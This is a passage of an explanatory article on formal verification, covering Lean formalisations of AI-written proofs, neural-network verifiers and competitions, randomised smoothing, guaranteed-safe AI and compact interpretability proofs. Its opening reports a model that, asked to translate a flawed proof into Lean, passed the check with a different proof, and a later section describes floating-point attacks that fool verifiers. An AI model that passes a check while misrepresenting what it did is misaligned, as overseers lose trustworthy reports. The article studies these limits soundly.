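Bastounis and colleagues give a much simpler illustration. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. It is true that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance of that proof established the claim, but it was no evidence for the argument the model had been asked to translate.

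A system that translates an argument into Lean, revising its code until Lean accepts it, will tend to replace the argument with a different proof. If the original argument has a mistake, no faithful translation will pass, so the system can succeed only by finding another proof. Even when the argument is correct, another proof may be easier to write in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch and the team noticed it only after two weeks of detailed checking.

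The Lean proof does not depend on the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, because the kernel checked every step using the weaker estimate. Someone who only wants to know whether version C is true can ignore the difference, and should read the final Lean statement and the definitions behind it. But the Lean proof is no basis for using the paper's version of the lemma in other work, because Lean has not checked that version.

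### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. For example, a textbook might pick a polynomial p and define n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is routine algebra if n exists, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then r has no value and the statement has no faithful translation.

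A simple case is the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. It equals zero when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so every n has a solution, and so the n in the textbook's definition does not exist. Lean still accepts a translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Then n is 0, r is 1, and the equation becomes 4 = 4.

They proved that no algorithm can always determine whether n exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. For any computer program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Asking whether some n has no solution is therefore the same as asking whether the program runs forever on some input. This question combines "some" input with "every" step, and is harder than asking whether the program halts on one particular input. Definitions with more alternations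 between "some" and "every" give still harder questions, without limit.

The theorem applies only to a translator that must always finish, and must either give a faithful translation or correctly report that there is none. It does not cover a translator that can also answer "I don't know", or one that asks the author to prove that n exists before going on. The theorem also does not show that any particular statement is impossible to translate. Human translators who followed a fixed procedure would face the same limit.

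It also doesn't explain the mismatch in Lemma 8.6. The paper gives the number of additional derivatives as four, which is neither ambiguous nor undecidable. A better explanation is that the formalisation only had to pass Lean's check. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra specifically about this lemma, it identified the discrepancy in under four minutes. Models can therefore help find mistranslations, but Meta's textbooks show that a model's approval is not enough.

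### Consistency and Gödel's second theorem

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if Lean's axioms and rules led to a contradiction, because every statement would then have a proof. De Moura explained that the bug in the Collatz case was in the program, not in the theory it implements.

It might seem that a proof assistant could settle the matter by checking a proof of its own theory's consistency. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 why it cannot. Take a theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Proofs in T are finite strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so the claim that no proof in T ends in "0 = 1" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, Con(T). *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* is that if T is consistent, T cannot prove Con(T). The argument has four steps:

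1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that, provably in T, is equivalent to the claim that T has no proof of G.
2. Suppose T had a proof of G. T could then verify that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. If T is consistent, it therefore has no proof of G.
3. T is strong enough to carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if Con(T), then G".
4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible by step 2 if T is consistent.

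Better training cannot get a learned system around this theorem, because if T is consistent, it contains no proof of its own consistency. Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent.

A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger theory. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that the theory behind an earlier version of Lean is consistent if standard set theory, with certain added axioms about very large sets, is consistent. In about a century of work with set theory, nobody has found a contradiction in its present axioms. This is partly the kind of evidence that once supported Pólya's conjecture, since consistency is a Π₁ claim and each derivation without a contradiction is one more instance. But mathematicians also have a picture of what the axioms describe, which gives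 them some reason to expect that no contradiction will be found.

Consistency alone guarantees more for universal claims than for existence claims. Suppose that T is consistent and proves the Π₁ statement "every w passes the test". If some w failed, T could carry out the test on it and prove that it failed, contradicting the assumption that T is consistent. The statement must therefore be true. This covers impossibility claims such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

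A consistent theory can prove a false existence claim. For example, if T is a consistent theory to which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies, adding the axiom that T is inconsistent produces another consistent theory. This new theory proves that some string is a proof of "0 = 1" in T, but no such string exists. If a proof gives a specific example of what it claims exists, readers can avoid this problem by checking the example themselves.

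### The remaining doubt compared with human refereeing

A referee who works without a proof assistant has to follow every step of a paper, and one mistake in 166 pages may invalidate it. A reader who relies on Lean has much less to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem takes one line to state: for n > 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The Navier–Stokes statement takes more care to read because it involves definitions of smoothness, finite energy and what counts as a solution, but these are still a small part of the code.

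Referees also miss different mistakes from those that get past a kernel. They overlook wrong signs and false steps that seem obvious, which are common in honest work. The Collatz disproof needed unusual code that bypassed Lean's normal processing and an unrelated bug in the second kernel. An ordinary slip by a mathematician or a model is very unlikely to meet those conditions. The danger is greater with a system that gets many attempts and is rewarded for acceptance, so its proofs should be checked with comparator and up-to-date independent kernels.

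Checking is also easy to repeat. When developers fix a kernel, a computer can recheck old proofs with the new version, whereas nobody can referee the whole mathematical literature again. The old proofs may need updating first, because definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean can break in the next (Computational Complexity, 2026).

Lean gives the least protection against errors in translating the statement. A specialist reading ordinary language assumes that a period is greater than 0, but someone reading Lean code has to notice that the condition is missing. The most useful human check of the Navier–Stokes result would therefore be for specialists in fluid dynamics and in Lean to read the final formal statement together. If that statement is faithful, there should be less doubt about version C than about a paper of this length after ordinary refereeing. The argument in OpenAI's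 paper still needs a referee, because Lean checked a different argument.

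## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Lean can check a proof that a network has written. Engineers can also prove statements about the network itself, because a trained network is a fixed formula. *Neural-network verification* means proving by computation that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set.

### What a verifier has to prove

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output. The set is usually infinite. For example, it might contain every version of a photograph in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 1/255 of the full range, and the property might be that the network's label stays the same. The formal statement of the allowed inputs and the property is called the *specification*.

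A *verifier* is a program that tries to settle such a problem. If it finds an allowed input that violates the property, that input is a witness, and anyone can check it by running the network. To prove the property, the verifier must show that such an input is impossible.

Researchers often treat verification as a satisfiability problem. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) shows the usual way to translate a network into a formula, with one equation for each unit. The verifier adds the conditions that the input is allowed and that the output violates the property. If no values satisfy the equations and both conditions, the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every allowed input.

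### A network small enough to verify by hand

The units in many networks apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network with two such units computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 2, and the claim is that the output always lies between 0 and 1. Testing x = −1, 0.5 and 2 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which fits the claim but leaves infinitely many inputs untested.

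*Interval arithmetic* tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The upper bound of 2 combines the largest value of ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 2, with the smallest value of ReLU(x − 1), which occurs only when x is at most 1.

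Splitting the inputs at 0 and 1, and writing each unit as an expression in x, gives the exact answer.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The rows cover every allowed input, and the output is between 0 and 1 in every row, which proves the claim. Each row here covers infinitely many inputs, unlike a row in the earlier table of logical assignments.

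Splitting would not have been enough without the expressions in x. For x from 1 to 2, interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so it proves only that the output is at most 2. Cutting the range of x into 100 equal pieces would lower that bound only to 1.01. The expression x − (x − 1) gives exactly 1 because x cancels.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

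A network with thousands of units has far too many cases to list. Many verifiers therefore enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) is never above the line that joins 0 at z = l to u at z = u. It is never below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, this gives

ReLU(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1),

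and therefore

f(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as high as 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = ⅔, x cancels and the bound is 4/3. A similar calculation shows that the output is at least −1/3. These bounds are much tighter, but they still do not prove the claim.

Splitting once, at x = 0, is enough to finish the proof, without also splitting at x = 1. If x is at most 0, both units output 0. If x is between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is x, and x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. The line above ReLU(x − 1) is now x/2, and the line below it can be x − 1. The output is therefore at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative on this range.

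This combination of bounds and splits is called *branch and bound*:

1. The verifier calculates bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds prove the property, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative, and treats the two possibilities as separate cases.
4. It repeats the process in each case until it has proved the property in all of them, found a counterexample or run out of time.

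α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, works this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. The α stands for adjustable slopes like the one above, which the program tunes automatically to tighten the bounds. The β stands for multipliers that allow the bounds to use the conditions added by each split, such as "this unit's input is negative". The program calculates bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor.

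The main methods offer different guarantees, assuming exact arithmetic and programs without bugs.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or linear bounds without splitting | Yes | No |
| Case splitting with a solver for linear inequalities | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Branch and bound that can split every unit and solve the final cases exactly | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |

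Splitting makes a method complete because a ReLU network is linear once every unit is fixed as either active, with output equal to its input, or inactive, with output 0. An ordinary solver for linear inequalities can then determine whether each combination of fixed units contains a violation. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations, so a complete method may take too long to be practical.

Some programs only search for counterexamples, and failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. SobolBox, which also took part in the 2026 competition, samples the network's outputs and may answer that the property holds if no sample comes close to violating it. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

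### Reluplex and the difficulty of verification

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how a solver can avoid most of the splits. The method extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It stores each unit's values before and after the ReLU separately, and temporarily allows pairs that don't satisfy the ReLU function during the search.

Suppose we want to know whether the output of the small example can reach 0.5. The search might start at x = 0, where the output is 0, and raise the output to 0.5. The first unit's output must then be 0.5, although its input is still 0. Raising x to 0.5 fixes this mismatch. The other unit's input is then −0.5, so its output is 0, as it should be. All the values now agree, so x = 0.5 shows that the output can reach 0.5, and the search didn't need to split a unit into its two cases. In the experiments,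 Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the search cannot always be quick, unless P equals NP. They translated satisfiability problems into networks. With 1 for true, 0 for false and 1 − x for "not x", as before, the clause (x or y) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

which is 0 if x and y are both 0, and 1 otherwise. A network can add up the outputs for all the clauses, so asking whether the total can equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable. For the earlier formula with four clauses, the total is 3 on every assignment, since each assignment breaks exactly one clause.

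The network's inputs can also be fractions, and x = y = ½ gives a total of 4, so the translation has to exclude fractions. The formula in *Reluplex* for excluding them does not work as printed, since it also allows ½. An additional output x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring this output to be 0 leaves only those two values, which makes the proof work.

A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. If every true property of every such network had a short proof, every unsatisfiable formula would have one too, which most researchers do not expect. But the result concerns the worst case, and the networks that people train may be much easier to verify.

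### The aircraft-collision networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 small trained networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

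For an earlier system, certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points.

Reluplex proved, for all 42 networks tested, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved, for 41 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on four others. The 41 proofs took nearly 110 hours and about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer splits than the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units in a single network with 300 units.

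Reluplex also found a case where a network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In another case, the problem was in the specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

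None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would also require a proof about how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

Verifiers have since become much faster. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the annual competition, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in 47. The settled problems include the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. α,β-CROWN, running on newer hardware, took about two seconds on many of them.

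### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. Thirteen tools competed, up from the seven listed by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The five tools with the highest scores had these results in 2026:

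| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, although some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. By contrast, no tool proved any of the 45 properties of some traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, although α,β-CROWN found violations of 36. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The set of allowed inputs and the type of units also matter.

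Another set of problems used image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One classifier labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier's label is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. Each proof covers infinitely many variations of one image, but the 66.0% figure is still a test score, because the 10,000 test images are only a sample of those the classifier might receive.

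#### False counterexamples and false proofs

A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received 955 penalties, and its developer reported that a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers can easily catch this kind of error by running the network on each proposed counterexample.

A false claim that a property holds is harder to detect. The organisers notice it only if another tool finds a real counterexample or they already know the answer. They therefore include some problems with known answers, such as a set of networks built from logical formulas whose satisfiability is known. Another set, SoundnessBench, includes networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, received one.

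The results are less informative when nobody knows the correct answers. One set of 200 problems about vision transformers excluded the cases in which its designers could find a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On another set of image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's answers to the transformer problems may all be correct, but a program that always answered "holds" without analysing the networks would have got the same score.

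Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A language model therefore helped to write a program that certifies other networks. Vibecheck's clean record in testing is encouraging, but it does not prove that the program is correct.

### Verifiers that supply proofs

Some verifiers, like conventional satisfiability solvers, produce certificates that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifiers are usually too complicated to verify, but a small proof checker can be written in a language suited to proving the checker sound. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such certificates for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

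The small example shows what a certificate contains. Suppose the claim is that the output y never reaches 1.1. Let b stand for ReLU(x − 1), so that b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 1, and assume for contradiction that y ≥ 1.1. The certificate splits the inputs into two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then y + b = 0. But adding y ≥ 1.1 and b ≥ 0 gives y + b ≥ 1.1, so 0 ≥ 1.1.
- If x ≥ 0, then y + b = x. But adding y ≥ 1.1 and b ≥ x − 1 gives y + b ≥ x + 0.1, so 0 ≥ 0.1.

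Both cases are impossible, so the output never reaches 1.1. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the general form of the proof as a tree of case splits, where each final case has a list of multipliers like those in Farkas' lemma. In the example, all the multipliers are 1.

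These proofs can be very long. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their length depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shorten them.

Few verifiers produce proofs, according to *PICID* (2025). It reports only one known checker for such proofs that had itself been formally verified, and that checker did not support basic shortcuts that verifiers use, so it could handle only small networks. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that other checkers can read. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so for now the competition's results depend largely on the tools being correct.

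If a checker rejects a proof, the property may still hold, because the verifier may have reached the right answer with a faulty argument. Sometimes the argument is faulty in only one case, and another solver can supply a correct proof of that case.

### Exact arithmetic and rounding

Most verifiers treat networks as if they calculated with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation.

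In exact arithmetic, the output of the small example never exceeds 1 for any real number x. But the common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217. If x is 16,777,218, the computer rounds x − 1 to 16,777,216, and the network outputs 2. The program therefore violates a property that was correctly proved for real numbers. Rounding causes no such problem for x between −1 and 2, but nobody can assume rounding is harmless in a large network.

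Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding errors. For a trained network, their method searches for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks designed to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. These errors therefore can't be dismissed as rare accidents, because someone may choose the inputs or even the network to cause them.

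A verifier can also make rounding errors in its own calculations. Reluplex measured these errors and periodically rebuilt its equations to keep them small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. A checker that uses exact fractions would avoid making such errors itself, but would still need to allow for rounding errors in the network.

One remedy is to widen every bound enough to cover all possible rounding. According to its developers, PyRAT does this soundly on ordinary processors. A safety margin can also help. If a proof shows that the output stays at least 0.01 below a limit, and another calculation shows that rounding can change the output by less than 0.01, the program will respect the limit. The rounding analysis must match the program that will actually run, since adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

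Rounding also makes the competition harder to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could have different results in other software.

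### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works on networks of any size but does not provide certainty. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its best-known guarantee in 2019. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common label.

Let p be the probability that the network gives a particular label to a noisy copy, and suppose that p is more than ½. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the same label remains the most probable one for every image within a distance of

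σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

The formula comes from the case where the boundary between labels is flat. If an image is at distance d from a flat boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). Moving the image a distance d straight towards the boundary lowers this probability to ½. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary can make the probability fall faster.

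This theorem applies to every network and needs no information about its units. But nobody knows p exactly, so the user has to estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the earlier rule gives 95% confidence that p is above about 99.7%, and therefore that the label stays the same within about 2.7σ.

The guarantee applies to each image separately, as with self-correction, because the probability of a mistake comes from the noise that the user adds, not from the choice of image. The guarantee covers the most probable label under noise, which may differ from the label the network gives the original image. If the verifier is sound, a proof by α,β-CROWN has no such probability of error and covers the network itself.

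The verification competition has also included statistical methods. In a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's developers say that one of its methods handles larger networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### The distance to language models

Verifying a property of language is much harder than verifying a small change to an image. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list.

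For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box receives the correct label. The two best tools resolved all 1,080 problems, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding violations in the other 662. Even a successful proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording the researchers did not generate may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

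*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether small changes to the model's internal representation of a short text could change the most likely next word. The method multiplies its estimate of the possible change by a safety factor. For one size of change, the method certified 27 of 50 texts with a factor of 1.5, but tests found that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 20 texts, and tests found no wrong certificates.

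The researchers chose the larger factor because it passed their tests, so the result is closer to a statistical guarantee than to a proof. It also covers only the first word a model produces after each text, while a full answer may contain thousands of words, each of which affects what follows.

A faster verifier would still need a precise specification, such as "the label does not change". "The answer is harmless" is too vague, because the same instructions for handling a chemical safely might help one reader avoid an accident and help another cause one. Developers could train a classifier to recognise harmful answers and prove that the model never produces an answer the classifier rejects, but the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses.

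### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers think developers should nevertheless aim for proofs about powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of methods that each have three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

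Dalrymple and colleagues argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They think developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety if the system exceeds some level of risk or capability. They also argue that systems with such guarantees could compete with systems that lack them.

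The proposal does not always require a proof about the network. A separate program could block any action for which the system supplies no valid safety proof, just as Lean rejects a theorem without a valid proof. The network could then be large and unreliable, like any other system whose proposals are checked. Engineers already use learned Lyapunov functions in a similar way, with a solver verifying each function regardless of which network suggested it.

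Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a mathematical model, not the world. For threats involving human bodies or societies, nobody has a model detailed enough to predict the effects of an action, or the measurements needed to apply such a model. A proof based on a poor model that an action is harmless provides little protection and may give false confidence.

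This objection is strong against a promise to prove that an AI system will never cause harm, but much weaker against narrow guarantees. In ACAS Xu, a verifier can prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" for a certain range of sensor readings. To prove that aircraft will not collide, engineers would also have to assume that the sensors are accurate, that the aircraft turn as instructed and that the other pilot behaves within certain limits. They can test each assumption separately. If two aircraft collided despite a valid proof, at least one assumption must have been false.

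## Proving that a network has learned a mathematical function exactly

A proof about arithmetic doesn't need the assumptions about sensors and pilots that a proof about aircraft depends on. "The output is the sum of the two inputs" is already a precise specification. If somebody proves that a trained network meets it on every input, the network's correctness is a theorem rather than an inference from its good record. When the number of possible inputs is small, the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them.

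### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

*Modular addition* works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained small transformers on examples of such sums. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can quickly test them all. If every output is right, the test proves that the network adds correctly modulo 113, just as the table of four assignments proved a formula unsatisfiable. The test also accounts for rounding, because it runs the actual program on that computer.

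But a list of 12,769 correct answers gives no clue to why the network succeeds, and none of it carries over to a network trained with a different modulus. Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the parameters and found that the network had learned a method based on rotation:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k is a *frequency*, and the network uses a handful of them.
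2. It combines the points for a and b into a point at the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), adds up the scores for all its frequencies and picks the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at whole turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. This proves that the method works for every pair, and the same argument holds for any other prime modulus. One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin between right and wrong answers would be tiny. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with k = 1 but −0.61 with k = 40, so adding several frequencies separates right answers from wrong ones much more clearly.

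The network developed this method during training. Early on, it got every training example right but did badly on other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply only much later, a pattern known as *grokking*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to principled understanding. To track this change, Nanda and colleagues removed either the key frequencies or all the others and measured the network's errors. Both measures improved steadily before the jump, so the general method was already developing while test accuracy was still poor.

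However, a trained network follows the rotation method only approximately. Its points are slightly off the circle, and some of its parameters have no recognisable role. To extend a proof of the method to the network, somebody has to prove that these imperfections are too small to change any answer.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, attempted part of this for a related method. They trained 151 transformers on addition modulo 59, long enough to get all 3,481 pairs right. These networks treat the two numbers as points on a circle, take the midpoint between them and double its angle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°. Their midpoint is at 90°, and doubling this gives 180°, which is 6. The method fails for 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. With 59 positions, no two points are exactly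 opposite, but some nearly are, and the networks compensate with additional waves at twice the frequency.

The doubling happens in a layer of 512 ReLU units. Yip and colleagues showed that the units approximate an integral, with each unit contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation error was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The best bounds they could prove on this error without trying every input were 48% to 70%, more than ten times the actual error. The bounds cover only this layer, so they do not prove that the network's answers are right.

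### How an explanation shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds on the accuracy of whole networks. A *compact proof* takes much less computing than running the network on every input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs and wrong on about 13,000. Some of these networks therefore make mistakes, and the most anyone can prove about them is that their accuracy is high.

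Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from the network's parameters. The argument, which people need to make only once, shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. A record of the program's run on a particular network completes the proof, so the number of operations in that run is a good measure of the proof's length.

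In these networks, an *attention* step gives each of the four numbers a weight, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the number with the most weight. If the input is 10, 10, 10 and 11, the 11 still gets about 53% of the total weight. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

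This account lets the proof skip most inputs. Attention produces a weighted average, so mixing several smaller numbers cannot cause a larger error than repeating the worst of them. To cover the input 12, 7, 40, 9, the proof can therefore check simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 9 and 7, 7, 40, 9. The last number stays the same because the network produces its answer at that position. Every input can be reduced this way to inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks' output, so the proof assumes the worst order instead of trying each one.

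Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. They also tested their approach on 604 networks that read lists of other lengths. The main results for lists of four numbers were as follows:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
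| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It leaves 4.7% of inputs unsettled, though the network may be right on nearly all of them. Replacing more parts of the network with simple approximations lowered the guaranteed accuracy to between 28% and 68% in most cases, and a few strategies guaranteed almost nothing.

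Bounds become loose when a proof treats related quantities as independent, as interval arithmetic did with x − (x − 1). Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 10, but adding the worst case of each part gives 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues' averaging step would move the −y into the first part before the worst cases are calculated, which gives the exact total. In their actual proofs, this step raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

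### Errors with no pattern

Even when a network is well understood, the explanation leaves out small errors that a proof must account for. In the attention step, the simple pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so the leftover errors are small. But the attention weights come from multiplying several matrices (tables of parameters), and a shorter proof has to avoid multiplying them in full. If the proof instead approximates each matrix separately, it must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

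Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that later work might estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst case. That could produce much more realistic figures for large networks, but they would no longer be proved.

### Combining rearrangements

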